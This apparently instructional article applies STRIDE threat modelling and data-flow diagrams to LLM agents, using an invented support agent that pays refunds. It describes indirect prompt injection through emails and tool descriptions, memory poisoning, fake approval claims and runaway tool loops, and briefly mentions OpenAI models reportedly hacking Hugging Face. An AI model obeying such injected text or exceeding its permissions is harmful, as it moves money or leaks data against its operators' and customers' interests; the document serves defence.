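# Threat modelling and supply-chain analysis for agents built on language models

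## Threat modelling, STRIDE and the parts of an agent

Threat modelling is the practice of working out, before an attacker does, how a system could be harmed, preferably while the design is still easy to change. The people who build the system draw it, look for ways someone could misuse it, and decide what to do about each one. The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?*, a statement by fifteen practitioners, defines it as analysing representations of a system with security and privacy in mind. Because the team analyses a representation, it can start before any code exists, but it will probably miss whatever the drawing leaves out.

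An agent is a program in which a language model decides, step by step, which tools to call to carry out a task. It may send email, change records or run code because of text it has read, often written by a stranger. Engineers developed the basic methods for analysing agents long before agents existed, for use on operating systems and office software.

### The four questions

Most threat modelling today follows four questions, according to Adam Shostack, the consultant who popularised them, in *Understanding The Four-Question Framework for Threat Modeling* (2024). Teams often answer the first, "What are we working on?", with a data-flow diagram, which shows the system's parts and the data that moves between them. The second, "What can go wrong?", produces a list of threats. For the third, "What are we going to do about it?", the team decides whether to reduce each risk, remove its cause, accept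 it or transfer it to someone else. The fourth, "Did we do a good job?", began as a mechanical check on whether the team had a diagram, had found threats and had fixed the resulting bugs. It now also covers whether the effort was worth the time.

Shostack objects when people change the first question from "What are we working on?" to "What are we building?" The new wording suggests that the team must analyse the whole system, including finished parts that are hard to change, whereas "working on" keeps attention on the current part. He concedes that some practitioners worry about threats that only appear when all the parts are considered together, but he thinks that the wider the view, the smaller the share of findings that anyone can act on. That worry deserves more weight for agents than he gives it, because one new tool can change what an attacker could do with all the others.

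The Manifesto, which Shostack also signed, includes "good enough" in its fourth question. He accepts that the phrase helps organisations that are just starting, but thinks it draws attention away from whether the work improves over the years.

### STRIDE

The second question is hard to answer from scratch. STRIDE, a list of six kinds of threat, gives it some structure. Loren Kohnfelder and Praerit Garg presented the list to their colleagues at Microsoft in *The threats to our products* (1999) and recommended that every product team use it during design. The article ran in an internal journal and was not public for more than a decade, according to Shostack + Associates' *20 Years of STRIDE*.

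Kohnfelder and Garg also defined three terms that people still mix up. A threat is a possible event, malicious or not, that would have an undesirable effect on the system. A vulnerability is the flaw that makes the threat possible, and an attack is what an intruder does to exploit the flaw. Suppose a program sends passwords over a network unencrypted. The threat is that someone might learn a password and log in as its owner, the vulnerability is the missing encryption, and the attack is listening on the line and then logging in. A team can find threats from the design alone, but many vulnerabilities only show up in the finished code.

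*STRIDE chart* (Shostack, 2007) pairs each category with the security property it violates. The examples below follow that chart and MDN's *Threat modeling frameworks and tools*, a documentation page for web developers.

| Category | Property violated | Meaning | Example from ordinary software |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | Authentication | Pretending to be someone or something else | A fake login page collects a user's password |
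| Tampering | Integrity | Changing data or code without permission | A shopper edits a hidden field in a checkout form |
| Repudiation | Non-repudiation (the ability to prove who did what) | Denying an action when nobody can prove otherwise | A user deletes data and the system has no record of the deletion |
| Information disclosure | Confidentiality | Exposing information to people who have no right to it | A company's customer list appears on a public website |
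| Denial of service | Availability | Making a system unusable or slow for its users | Endless requests bog down a web server |
| Elevation of privilege | Authorisation | Gaining abilities without permission | An ordinary user obtains administrator rights |

The STRIDE definitions have shifted a little over time. In 1999 the first entry was spoofing of *user* identity, and Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Tool threats* still describes spoofing as using another person's login details. Shostack's chart is broader, and its examples include posing as microsoft.com or as a Windows system file. The broader definition suits agents better because an impostor may pose as a program the agent relies on.

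The six categories also overlap. Kohnfelder and Garg point out that an attacker who spoofs an identity can also conceal who performed an action, which is repudiation, and that elevation of privilege can make tampering possible. So it matters little which category a team files a threat under, as long as the categories help the team think of it. According to Shostack, the categories are useful because brainstorming works much better with some structure, as Microsoft found after first asking its engineers simply to brainstorm. People disagree about whether six categories are enough for agents.

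### One turn of the loop

A language model only takes in text and puts out text. The harness, the ordinary code around the model, performs actions such as opening a file or issuing a refund. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* uses the word in this sense for Codex, the company's coding agent, whose harness contains the core loop and the logic for carrying out actions.

The example throughout is an invented customer-service system called the support agent. A customer writes to ask where her parcel is. The harness builds the context, which is all the text the model receives at this step: the company's standing instructions, descriptions of the available tools, anything saved from earlier conversations, and the customer's message. The model responds with a tool call, a short piece of structured text that names a tool (here, one that looks up orders) and gives its arguments (the order number).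 The harness runs the lookup, adds the resulting record to the context, and runs the model again. This cycle repeats until the model produces a reply to the customer instead of another tool call.

The news article *OpenAI spills technical details about how its AI coding agent works* gives the same sequence for Codex. One request can take many turns. In an example from ByteByteGo's *How OpenAI Codex Works*, the agent is asked to fix a bug. It reads several files, runs the tests, edits the code, reruns the tests, corrects a formatting problem and runs the tests once more.

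Two features of this loop matter for security. First, the harness stands between every tool call and its execution, so it is the natural place to enforce a firm rule, such as an upper limit on refunds. The model may fail to follow a limit that is stated only in its instructions. Second, the context grows, so a sentence from the first tool result is normally still there when the model produces its fifth tool call, unless the harness has trimmed it. Harnesses do trim the context, and InfoQ's *OpenAI Begins Article Series on Codex CLI Internals* (2026) mentions context management strategies among the things that the Codex loop has to handle.

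### Tools, tool servers and MCP

A tool is a function that the harness can run, or have another program run, when the model calls it. The tool description is the text in the model's input that states what the function does and which arguments it takes. According to *Tools* (2026), a page of the Model Context Protocol specification discussed below, a tool's definition contains a name, a plain-language description and a schema, which formally lists the expected arguments. The page's sample weather tool has the description "Get current weather information for a location" and takes one argument, a city name or postal code. The definition may also contain annotations about the tool's behaviour, which the specification requires clients to treat as untrusted unless they come from a trusted server.

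A tool server is a program that offers tools to an agent. Agents usually connect to tool servers through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), an open protocol that Anthropic introduced in November 2024. Claude, GitHub Copilot and Cursor had all adopted it by early 2026, according to *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalogue of 38 kinds of threat to systems that use the protocol.

The Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026) divides the work among three roles. The host is the application that contains the harness and manages access to the model. For each server, the host creates one client, a connector that communicates only with that server. The server supplies the tools, either from the same machine or over the internet. The client requests the server's list of tools, and the host puts their names, descriptions and schemas into the context. When the model produces a call, the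 client forwards it to the server and returns the result.

By design, a server should not be able to read the whole conversation or see into other servers; the full history stays with the host. This partly protects each server's data from the others. But the descriptions and results from all the servers enter a single context, where text from one server can affect which call the model makes to another. The protocol leaves it to the host to control this. Error messages can enter the context too, because the specification recommends that clients pass a tool's execution errors to the model so that it can correct its arguments and try again. The specification also recommends, but does not require, that a person always be able to refuse a tool call, so a threat modeller has to check whether a given host offers that choice.

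Older descriptions of the Model Context Protocol (MCP), including the one by Shen and colleagues, refer to a session between client and server, which the revision of 28 July 2026 removed. The protocol's *2026-07-28 release candidate* (2026) explains that a client used to open a connection with a handshake and then attach a session identifier to every request, whereas each request now carries everything the server needs to process it. A server that needs to remember something between calls, such as a shopping basket, can return an identifier in a tool result, and the model passes it back as an argument in the next call. The maintainers prefer this because the model can see the identifier and reason about it. Threat modellers should note that the identifier is now in the context alongside text from other sources. Under the MCP specification's guidance, servers with authenticated callers should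 check the caller's authorisation on every call and should not treat possession of the identifier as proof of a right to access the basket.

Two other parts of an agent, skills and memory, consist largely of text. A skill is an installable folder of written instructions, often with scripts, for a kind of task, such as handling a warranty claim. Memory is information that the harness stores during one task and puts back into the context in a later one. For example, the support agent might keep a note that a customer prefers replies in French. Memory makes the agent more useful, but it also lets a false or hostile note outlast the conversation in which someone planted it.

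### Prompt injection

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow an attacker's instructions. It is direct when the attacker types it into the agent's input, as a dishonest customer could do in the support agent's chat window. It is indirect when the text arrives in data that the agent reads, such as a web page, an uploaded document or the delivery note on an order. Shen and colleagues also count tool descriptions, and the descriptions of arguments in a tool's schema, as possible carriers. With indirect injection, the person the agent is working for may never see the text that misdirected it.

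The cause is that the model receives its context as one stream of text. The harness fetched each piece itself, so it can record whether that piece came from the company, the customer or a database. Harnesses mark where each piece begins and ends, and developers train models to give more weight to some pieces than to others. These measures make a model less likely to follow stray instructions in a retrieved document, but nothing enforces the separation.

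Databases once had a similar weakness. Programs pasted user input directly into database commands, and attackers typed text that the database then executed. Engineers fixed this with queries that carry the command and the data separately, so that the database never interprets the data as a command. Language models in ordinary use have no such separation, because a model has to read a retrieved document to use it and also receives its instructions by reading.

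Shen and colleagues slightly overstate the case when they call this a new class of attack with no direct equivalent in classical software security. Kohnfelder and Garg already listed cases in which a trusted program runs untrusted data as code, under elevation of privilege. The difference is that the old fix, a strict boundary between data and code, is not available here.

### A supply chain made partly of text

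A software supply chain consists of everything from outside that goes into a system, the people who make it, and the channels through which it arrives. For an ordinary web application, that means mainly code: libraries, the packages those libraries depend on, the tools that build the program, and the updates to all of them. Someone who can alter any of these may be able to alter the application without attacking it directly.

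An agent has the same kinds of suppliers as ordinary software, and others too. Its model usually comes from another company, its tool servers may belong to third parties, and its skills may come from a public collection. Much of what these suppliers deliver is prose that can change how the agent behaves. Rewriting the manual of an ordinary library doesn't affect the programs that use it, but rewriting a tool description may lead the model to call a different tool, or the same tool with different arguments. No code has changed, so an inventory that covers only code would miss the change.

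Some of this text is never installed, because a remote tool server sends its descriptions while the agent is running. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) specification allows the set of tools to change over time, so the description in the agent's context may differ from the one a reviewer read. Each list of tools can come with a lifetime during which a client may treat it as fresh, and in the specification's sample response this is five minutes. In March 2026, Shen and colleagues wrote that MCP did not require cryptographic proof of a server's identity or of the integrity of its content, and that trust depended on the server's web address or its location on disk.

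Kohnfelder and Garg described a closely related problem, trust abuse, in which a product from a trusted source violates its user's privacy, intentionally or not. They placed it outside the six STRIDE categories, among the threats that software alone could not fully address and that also called for policies and procedures.

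## Drawing the agent's data-flow diagram and its trust boundaries

A data-flow diagram of an agent has to show who can supply text to the model, because that text can change what the agent does. Drawing it takes four steps: listing the system's elements, drawing every flow of data between them, marking who can write the text on each flow, and drawing the trust boundaries. The third step, which ordinary diagrams leave out, comes from information-flow control, a branch of security research in which labels follow data through a program.

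### The notation

An external entity is a person or system outside the team's control, such as a customer. A process is running code that transforms or forwards data. A data store keeps data, and a data flow carries it from one element to another. Diagrams commonly show external entities as rectangles, processes as rounded rectangles, stores as drums and flows as arrows. According to *Introducing the Cyber-Physical Data Flow Diagram to Improve Threat Modelling* (2026), these four elements come from system analysis, and security engineers added the trust boundary later.

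In a data-flow diagram, a dashed line or box marks a trust boundary, where data or control passes between parties or privilege levels that should not fully trust each other. *Trust Boundary Semantic Gaps* (2026) defines the boundary as the change in security assumptions between the two sides, as distinct from the interface that data passes through. The distinction matters for agents because one connection can deliver texts that require different assumptions.

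Shostack now prefers "boundary" to "trust boundary" because "trust" confused some of his students. Shostack + Friends' *Boundaries, Not Trust Boundaries* says people use "boundary" for a place, for the policy that applies there and for the system that enforces the policy. A dashed line records only the place, so the team should write the policy and the program that enforces it beside the line. The same post attributes the failures that led OpenAI's models to hack Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, partly to not considering how to make boundaries work.

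### The elements of the support agent

The support agent handles 500 customer emails a day. It answers questions about orders and pays refunds. Refunds up to 50 euros are automatic, those from 50 to 200 euros need an employee's approval, and there is no daily limit.

The system has three external entities: the customer, the employee and the payment provider. Its five processes are the harness, the hosted model (run by another company), a third-party server for the mail tool, a refund agent that decides on refunds, and a refund tool that sends payment instructions. Its three stores are the customer database, the memory and the log. Teams can check such a list against Microsoft's *Complete AI threat modeling*, which calls for mapping where the system builds prompts, uses memory, calls tools, takes in outside data and waits for human approval.

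The hosted model could also count as an external entity. Microsoft's *Data-flow diagram elements* puts third-party APIs in that class, and course notes from the University of Minnesota reserve it for things the team does not get to design. The choice matters because the usual form of STRIDE checks an external entity only for spoofing and repudiation, but a process for all six kinds of threat. Nagaraja and Bahsi, in *Cyber Threat Modeling of an LLM-Based Healthcare System*, drew their model as a process, partly because they ran it on their own infrastructure. They write that they would have treated a model reached over the internet as an external entity.

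That rule works badly for an agent. A hostile email can misdirect a hosted model just as easily as a local one, and Nagaraja and Bahsi themselves classify prompt injection as tampering, which the check on external entities leaves out. The support agent's diagram therefore shows the hosted model and the mail server as processes, placed outside the company's boundary because someone else runs them. The payment provider stays an external entity because it receives instructions but returns nothing that the agent reads.

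### The flows and their writers

The table lists the 17 flows. "All three" means the company, the customer and the maker of the mail server, whose texts all enter the model's context. "Customer" means anyone who sends mail to the company's address, including people who have never bought anything.

| No. | Flow | What it carries | Who can write or influence it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Customer to mail server | Emails and attachments | Customer |
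| 2 | Mail server to customer | Replies | All three |
| 3 | Mail server to harness | Tool descriptions, emails, error messages | Mail server's maker, customer |
| 4 | Harness to mail server | Calls to fetch and send mail | All three |
| 5 | Harness to model | The whole context | All three |
| 6 | Model to harness | Tool calls and draft replies | All three |
| 7 | Harness to customer database | Lookups | All three |
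| 8 | Customer database to harness | Order records, including delivery notes | Company, customer |
| 9 | Harness to memory | Notes to keep | All three |
| 10 | Memory to harness | Notes from earlier conversations | All three |
| 11 | Harness to refund agent | Refund request, with a reason in free text | All three |
| 12 | Refund agent to harness | Decision on the request | All three |
| 13 | Refund agent to refund tool | Order number and amount | All three |
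| 14 | Refund tool to payment provider | Payment instruction | All three |
| 15 | Refund agent to employee | Approval request, with the reason | All three |
| 16 | Employee to refund agent | Yes or no | Employee |
| 17 | Harness to log | Copies of emails, calls and results | All three |

A quick check for mistakes, from Edinburgh Napier University course notes, is that every flow must start or end at a process. All 17 flows in the diagram do. An arrow straight from the customer database to memory would fail the check, because some program has to move the data.

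In flow 3, tool descriptions written by the mail server's maker and mail written by the customer arrive over the same connection. Encryption and a password on that connection can establish which server sent the text, but not who wrote it. A team that trusts the maker still has no reason to trust the customer, and a filter that scans only incoming emails will miss a hostile tool description.

### Trusting the model's output

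Nobody can reliably tell from the model's output which piece of the context caused it, so the team has to assume the worst. *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control* (2025) gives this assumption a formal basis. A text's integrity label can be the set of people who might have written it, and a text derived from several sources gets the union of their sets. If W(x) is the set of possible writers of x, and the context consists of the company's instructions, the tool descriptions and an email, then

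W(output) = {company} ∪ {mail server's maker} ∪ {customer}.

The output deserves only as much trust as the least trusted member of that set, here the customer. In his conference slides *When Guardrails Aren't Enough* (2025), David Brauchler of the security firm NCC Group likewise ties trust in a model to the least trusted input it receives.

A text's secrecy label can be the set of people allowed to read it, and combining texts leaves only the readers who appear in every set. *SPA* (2026), a design for agents that persist from one request to the next, tracks secrecy and integrity separately. When a value depends on several sources, its secrecy can only rise and its integrity can only fall.

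These cautious rules quickly become impractical. Suppose only the company may read the standing instructions, while both the company and the customer may read the order record. A reply based on both then gets the label "company only", and a strict system would refuse to send it to the customer even if it only gives a delivery date. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) calls the end state label explosion, in which every piece of data carries every label and tracking them serves no purpose. The support agent comes close to this, because the customer can write or influence 16 of its 17 flows, all except the employee's yes or no.

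Labelling each flow as free text or a value of a fixed type restores some of the lost distinction. In *Analyzing Secure AI Architectures*, Brauchler recommends converting text from an untrusted model into a safe type, such as a whole number, before a trusted model receives it. A hostile email may still produce the wrong number, but a number cannot contain an instruction. Flow 13 carries only an order number and an amount, but flow 11 includes a reason in free text, so the refund agent reads sentences that a customer may have influenced. Ordinary code has to check the type, because a model doing so would itself be open to prompt injection.

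### Placing the boundaries

A trust boundary belongs where control passes to another party, or where part of the system gains a power its neighbours lack. Agents also need one where text from one conversation can enter another. Microsoft's *Trust boundary* recommends lines for large environments such as the internet and boxes for smaller ones such as a corporate network. The support agent's diagram has one line and three boxes.

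| Boundary | What it separates | Flows that cross it |
|---|---|---|
| Internet line | The customer from the mail server | 1, 2 |
| Company box | The harness, stores, refund agent, refund tool and employee from the mail server, hosted model and payment provider | 3, 4, 5, 6, 14 |
| Payments box, inside the company box | The refund agent and refund tool, which can move money, from everything else | 11, 12, 14, 15, 16 |
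| Memory box, inside the company box | Notes from earlier conversations from the current one | 9, 10 |

Thirteen flows cross at least one boundary, and flow 14 crosses two. Flows 7, 8, 13 and 17 cross none. For each crossing, Microsoft's *Evaluate application threats with threat modeling* requires authentication, authorisation and validation. The receiving side checks who is calling, what the caller may do and whether the data is acceptable.

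### Flows inside a boundary

Many teams would skip those four flows. In the practitioners' discussion *Why do we call them trust boundaries, anyway?*, one participant says that people draw a box around equally trusted parts and then ignore the threats inside it, though he calls this a sweeping generalisation.

Nagaraja and Bahsi diagram a healthcare system in which patients and doctors send questions to a web application, and an orchestrator queries a model, patient records and outside sources such as a medical knowledge base. The diagram has five entities, seven processes, four stores, 33 flows and eight boundaries. They treat components inside a boundary as trusted and generally exclude them from direct analysis. Their follow-up, *Goal-Driven Risk Assessment for LLM-Powered Systems* (2026), likewise assumes that flows inside a boundary are secure because the components there trust each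 other.

The rule makes sense for much ordinary software because code at the edge can, for example, reject anything that is not a valid date, and the code behind it can then rely on having a date. But no comparable check can establish that a paragraph contains no instructions to a model.

In an example from the follow-up study, an attacker hides an instruction in an outside source, and the model recommends a drug that the patient should not take. The hidden instruction first crosses a boundary into the orchestrator, where the team would look for it. Inside the orchestrator, it passes from the task executor, which fetches outside data, to the task planner, which writes the model's prompts. The model's harmful advice returns through the same two components. Under the rule, the team would assume that both internal steps are secure, even though the attack passes through them. In practice, the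 first study went beyond its rule, since it also examined a data store inside the orchestrator and listed tampering with its contents as a threat.

The same gap appears in the support agent. Flow 8 never leaves the company box, yet it brings in delivery notes that customers typed. Flow 13 stays inside the payments box, but a hostile email may have affected the amount it carries. Boundaries still help the team decide where to put checks, but the team needs the list of writers to decide which text remains untrusted after passing a check.

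### How finely to draw

Tufts University's *Overview of Threat Modeling* advises including just enough detail in the diagram to understand the system's security properties and attack surface, and labelling each arrow with the type of data and the protocol. For an agent, the team should draw two parts of one box separately if they receive text from different writers or have different powers.

A diagram that shows the whole agent as a single box fails this test. Merging the harness, model, memory, refund agent and refund tool would remove seven of the 17 flows. The diagram would still show an email going in and a payment coming out, but not the request through which the email leads to the payment.

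*Local LLM Agents as Vulnerable Runtimes* (2026), an audit of agents' source code, shows the harness in more detail than the support agent's diagram. It puts one trust boundary at the prompt builder, which assembles the model's input, and another at the code that dispatches tool calls and loads skills. It also splits tampering into two corresponding categories, because different code has to stop each kind. A team would need this detail to review the support agent's harness, but can start tracing an email through the whole system without it.

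The refund agent is a harder case because it contains its own harness and model, but the diagram shows it as one process. The diagram therefore doesn't show whether code or a model enforces the 50-euro limit. If nobody on the team knows, they should draw the harness and the model as separate processes.

Narrowing the analysis can also leave out too much. Díaz Ferreyra, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Emerging Challenges in Threat Modeling for GenAI-Augmented Systems*, drew a business system that reads customers' emails and produces market reports. The diagram has ten processes, seven stores, 27 flows and two external entities. They then analysed only the processes that use a model and the flows into and out of them, which left fewer than half of the flows. This cut was reasonable because emails and attachments flow directly into those processes. The same cut around the support agent's hosted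 model would keep only flows 5 and 6 and exclude the mail server, database and memory.

Some agents divide the work between two models, and their diagrams need a process for each. *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (2026) describes designs in which a planning model chooses the actions without seeing untrusted data. Drawing both models as one process would hide the separation that these designs depend on. The paper assumes that the user and the tools are trustworthy. Neither assumption holds for the support agent, because the customer may be the attacker and an outside company makes the mail server.

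### What agent diagrams often leave out

Labelling flow 3 simply "emails" leaves out the tool descriptions it also carries. *Model Context Protocol Threat Modeling and Analyzing Vulnerabilities to Prompt Injection* (Huang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested seven MCP clients and found that five did not check tool descriptions for hostile instructions before passing them to the model. People rarely catch these instructions either, because most never see a full tool description while the agent is running.

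The harness fills memory with notes that the model wrote after reading customers' emails, so a hostile note can come back through flow 10. Diagrams often show memory as a trusted store anyway, because the company hosts it. Brauchler (2024), in *Analyzing AI Application Threat Models*, warns that an attacker who controls data in another user's session can influence what the model tells that user. Information can also leak in the opposite direction. *Trustworthy Agentic AI Requires Deterministic Architectural Boundaries* (2026) argues that leakage between sessions becomes the default when what enters memory isn't labelled. The diagram should show whether each customer has a separate memory or all customers share one.

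Credentials, the passwords and keys that one part uses to prove its identity to another, are easy to forget because they travel alongside the data people are thinking about. Microsoft's *Visualize risk* includes a worked example that lists user credentials and session tokens on the same flow as the requests and responses. If the support agent's diagram labels flow 14 only "refund", it omits the key that the refund tool presents to the payment provider. A thief with that key might be able to move money without going through the agent. Huang and colleagues draw the server that issues access tokens as a separate component, and all five threats they list for it involve stolen or guessed tokens and credentials.

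The team should also note which parts share a credential. If the harness can use the refund tool's key, it can pay refunds without going through the refund agent, so the system doesn't enforce the boundary the diagram shows around payments.

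## Applying the six STRIDE categories to each part of the agent

Once the diagram is finished, the team asks what could go wrong at each part of it. There are two common ways to do this with STRIDE. In STRIDE-per-element, the team takes each entity, process, store and flow and considers the categories that apply to its type. In STRIDE-per-interaction, the team considers one exchange at a time, looking at who sends what to whom.

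### Which categories apply to which elements

Engineers at Microsoft first tried asking about every category for every part of a diagram. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, What does STRIDE have to do with threat modeling?* describes this as too ad hoc, and says the engineers later realised that some categories only make sense for certain types of element. Hernan, Lambert and colleagues match categories to element types in nearly the same way in *Threat Modeling*. Applying these matches to the support agent produces 97 questions.

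| Element type | Categories that apply | Number in the support agent | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| External entity | Spoofing, repudiation | 3 | 6 |
| Process | All six | 5 | 30 |
| Data store | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service; also repudiation if the store is a log | 3, including one log | 10 |
| Data flow | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service | 17 | 51 |
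| Total | | 28 | 97 |

The two accounts differ on whether repudiation applies to data stores. Microsoft includes it because logs are the usual defence against repudiation, and an attacker may flood a log to hide an action. Hernan and colleagues leave it out. Shostack, in *Experiences Threat Modeling at Microsoft*, limits it to stores that are logs, and the count above uses the same limit.

Shostack suggests that other organisations might extend or replace these assignments, which came from an unpublished analysis of known vulnerabilities. Microsoft's decision to leave out elevation of privilege for data stores looks doubtful for agents. Its reason is that a store has no privileges of its own, but a note in the support agent's memory can influence a model that has access to refunds. The team can still catch this under tampering with memory, as long as it traces the note's effects to the model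 and the actions the model can take.

### Elements or interactions

An interaction has an origin, a destination and something that passes between them, such as the login details a customer sends to a website. The per-interaction version of STRIDE has a larger lookup table, and Shostack's book calls the method "too complex to use without a reference chart handy".

In *Two architectural threat analysis techniques compared*, Tuma and Scandariato (2018) had 110 master's students analyse a home monitoring system in teams, using either per-element or per-interaction STRIDE. The per-element teams found 62% of the threats that the researchers had identified, and the per-interaction teams found 49%, a statistically significant difference. The methods did not differ significantly in correct threats per hour or in the share of reported threats that were correct.

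Mbaka and Tuma (2022), in *A replication of a controlled experiment with two STRIDE variants*, repeated the comparison with 45 students, mostly working in pairs. They also found no significant difference in speed or accuracy, but they didn't count missed threats, so their study cannot confirm the per-element method's advantage. Their statistical test didn't show that the methods were equivalent. In both experiments, students found fewer repudiation and elevation-of-privilege threats than threats of other kinds.

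For the support agent, STRIDE-per-element is the better starting point. It requires newcomers to use only the short table above, and it covers data at rest, such as notes kept in memory between conversations. STRIDE-per-interaction is more useful where one part relies on the identity of another. For example, it helps the team check whether the refund agent can confirm that a request came from the harness and not from another program. The team could add this analysis for the 13 flows that cross a trust boundary.

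Neither method follows an attack from start to finish. A hostile email reaches the payment provider through seven flows (1, 3, 5, 6, 11, 13 and 14), and each flow can look acceptable on its own. *Finding security threats that matter*, by Tuma, Sandberg and colleagues, compares per-element analysis with eSTRIDE, a variant that follows whole scenarios, in two industrial case studies. Participants found the same number of threats in a given time with either method, but those using eSTRIDE found twice as many high-priority ones. Teams that use per-element analysis can get some of this benefit by writing down the attacker's full path for each threat.

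### Cutting down the 97 questions

Many of the questions have a quick answer. Microsoft's *Threat Modeling Again, STRIDE per Element* counts at least 18 threats in a tiny diagram and says most of them aren't meaningful. For instance, if a programming interface treats every caller alike, it doesn't matter whether one caller impersonates another. The same reasoning would let the support agent's team ignore impostors who ask about opening hours, but not those who ask about orders. Both kinds of email arrive in the same mailbox, so the team has to keep the question about spoofing the customer.

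The team can cut the most questions from the flows. Fourteen of the 17 flows form pairs that carry data in opposite directions between the same two elements, such as flows 5 and 6 between the harness and the model. If each pair shares a connection, someone who can eavesdrop on one direction can usually eavesdrop on the other, and cutting the connection stops both. The team can then ask about information disclosure and denial of service once for each of the ten connections. It should still ask about tampering for every flow, because the two directions can have different writers. This leaves 37 questions about flows instead of 51, and 83 questions in total.

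Hernan and colleagues also allow teams to merge similar elements that use the same technology inside one trust boundary. For an agent, the merged elements should also have the same writers. The customer database and the memory might run on the same database software, but merging them would hide that the model writes only to the memory.

Teams also lose time by recording the same threat repeatedly. About 30% of the threats that students reported in Tuma and Scandariato's study were duplicates. A hostile instruction in an email could appear in the support agent's threat list as tampering with six different flows. It is better to record it once, where the attacker gets in, and list the other flows in its path. The later flows still need to be checked for other threats, such as a faulty refund agent changing an amount.

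The team should record the questions it dismisses, with a one-line reason for each. A reason such as "No harm, because the agent can only read public pages" stops being true when someone adds a refund tool. Hernan and colleagues recommend spending more effort on exposed flows without ignoring those inside a boundary.

A broad question can still miss a specific attack. *Threat Trees* (2014), an appendix to Shostack's book on threat modelling, breaks the questions for each type of element into more detailed ones. In an example from Hernan and colleagues, a question from an earlier set of such trees reveals that a salesperson could submit the same sales figures twice. The support agent has a similar problem if the refund tool pays again when an instruction is repeated. An instruction could be repeated without an attacker, since a harness may retry a call that seems to have failed.

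### One threat from each category

A useful threat entry names the element, the attacker, the path, the effect and any existing safeguard. Mbaka and Tuma counted a threat as wrong if it lacked a description or a stated assumption, which is one reason that, on average, fewer than half of each team's threats were correct. The entries below add some details to the support agent: the harness can look up any order, has no limit on turns and saves the model's notes without checking them, and all customers share one memory.

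| Category and element | Attacker | Path | Effect | Existing safeguard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing: employee | A customer | An email claims that a supervisor has approved a 180-euro refund. The model repeats the claim in the refund request (flow 11). | The refund agent pays without asking the employee | The approval rule, if code enforces it |
| Tampering: memory | Anyone who can send an email | An email presents a false refund policy as fact. The model writes a note about it (flow 9), which the harness adds to later conversations (flow 10). | Other customers get wrong answers or undue refunds | None |
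| Repudiation: refund agent | An employee | The employee approves a friend's 180-euro refund (flow 16). The refund agent pays it but doesn't record the approval. | Nobody can prove who approved the refund | The harness's log of the request and the decision |
| Information disclosure: harness | A customer | An email asks about a stranger's order. The harness fetches the record (flow 8), and the model includes it in the reply (flow 2). | The customer learns the stranger's address | None |
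| Denial of service: harness | A customer | An email contains an order number that causes an error at every lookup. The model keeps calling the lookup tool. | A large bill and slow replies to other customers | None |
| Elevation of privilege: refund agent | A customer with no claim to a refund | Instructions in an email lead the model to request 50 euros, which the refund agent pays automatically. | The customer obtains a payment that only the company may authorise | The 50-euro limit on each automatic refund |

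### Spoofing

A login system checks a password or a key, but a model has only text to go on, so a sentence claiming that a supervisor approved a refund may have the same effect as a real approval. The attacker doesn't have to steal the supervisor's password or break into their account.

The defence is to keep proof of identity out of the text that the model reads and writes. The employee's yes or no should go straight to code in the refund agent, attached to one order and one amount. The code can then ignore any claim of approval in the request.

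A server posing as the mail server could supply both the emails and the tool descriptions, so the harness should check the server's identity before it accepts either.

### Tampering

Memory poisoning, in which an attacker gets false or hostile text into an agent's memory, doesn't require anyone to exceed their permissions. In the support agent's case, the customer is allowed to send emails, the model to write notes, and the harness to save them. The attacker uses this normal process to store a false refund policy.

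The usual defences against tampering don't help much here. A cryptographic hash can show that a note hasn't changed since the harness saved it, but this note was false from the start. Deleting the original email doesn't remove the note.

The harness should therefore check each note when saving it. It could accept only fixed fields, such as a preferred language, and reject free text. It could also record which email each note came from, so that staff can remove every note that came from one sender's emails. Giving each customer a separate memory would confine a false note to the attacker's own conversations, though the note could still help the attacker get a refund. Each measure has a drawback. For example, an agent that can only remember a language will forget that a customer is waiting for a replacement part.

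### Repudiation

Repudiation matters even though a model has no reason to deny what it did, because the company still needs to know which text led to a tool call and who authorised it. A log entry that contains only "refund, 180 euros" omits both.

In the support agent's diagram, only the harness writes to the log. It records the refund request and the decision, but the approval passes directly between the employee and the refund agent. If the employee later denies having approved the refund, the company can show that it paid the money but not who approved it. The payment provider's records wouldn't show who approved it either. The diagram needs an eighteenth flow, from the refund agent to the log, carrying the employee's identity, the order, the amount and the time. The new flow adds three questions to the list.

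Explaining a model's decision also requires logging the context from that step and the exact version of the model, because running the model again later may not produce the same call. But storing every context puts customers' emails, addresses and complaints in one place, so this defence against repudiation also increases the risk of information disclosure.

Attackers can target the log itself, either by deleting it, as Shostack mentions, or by flooding it, as Microsoft mentions. An agent's log is also vulnerable because it contains text that customers wrote. If the company uses a model to search the log for suspicious behaviour, an instruction in an old email could mislead that model too.

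### Information disclosure

Hernan and colleagues point out that an attacker who can read a process's memory may not need to break into the database. A model's context plays a similar role, and an attacker might get its contents just by asking. Telling the model to keep something secret makes a leak less likely, but the safest approach is to leave out of the context any information that the person receiving the reply isn't allowed to see.

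Access control on the customer database doesn't prevent the leak listed in the table, because the harness has permission to read every order. The harness should limit each lookup to the customer it is serving, whose identity it has checked itself. If it relies on the sender's address, which an attacker may be able to forge, fixing the information disclosure requires fixing the spoofing problem first.

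Facts that are harmless separately can also become sensitive when combined. Shen and colleagues call this privacy inversion and give the example of an agent combining a person's name, location and schedule from separate sources. Checking each tool result on its own would miss this. Even without an attack, the hosted model's provider receives the whole context through flow 5, so the team should decide which customer data may leave the company.

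### Denial of service

Attackers usually need many requests to overload an ordinary web server, but with an agent one email may be enough, because the model's output determines how many more times the harness runs the model. Shen and colleagues list these runaway loops under resource exhaustion, or "denial of wallet", in which the service may stay up while the bill grows.

The cost grows faster than the number of turns because the harness sends the growing context to the model each time. If the context starts at c tokens (the word fragments in which models process text) and grows by k tokens per turn, the total input over n turns is

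nc + kn(n − 1)/2.

Suppose c is 4,000 and k is 500. An ordinary email that takes five turns uses 25,000 input tokens. An email that causes a loop of 200 turns uses 10.75 million, as much as 430 ordinary emails, or nearly a full day's work for the support agent. Trimming the context or getting a discount on repeated text would reduce the cost but wouldn't stop the loop.

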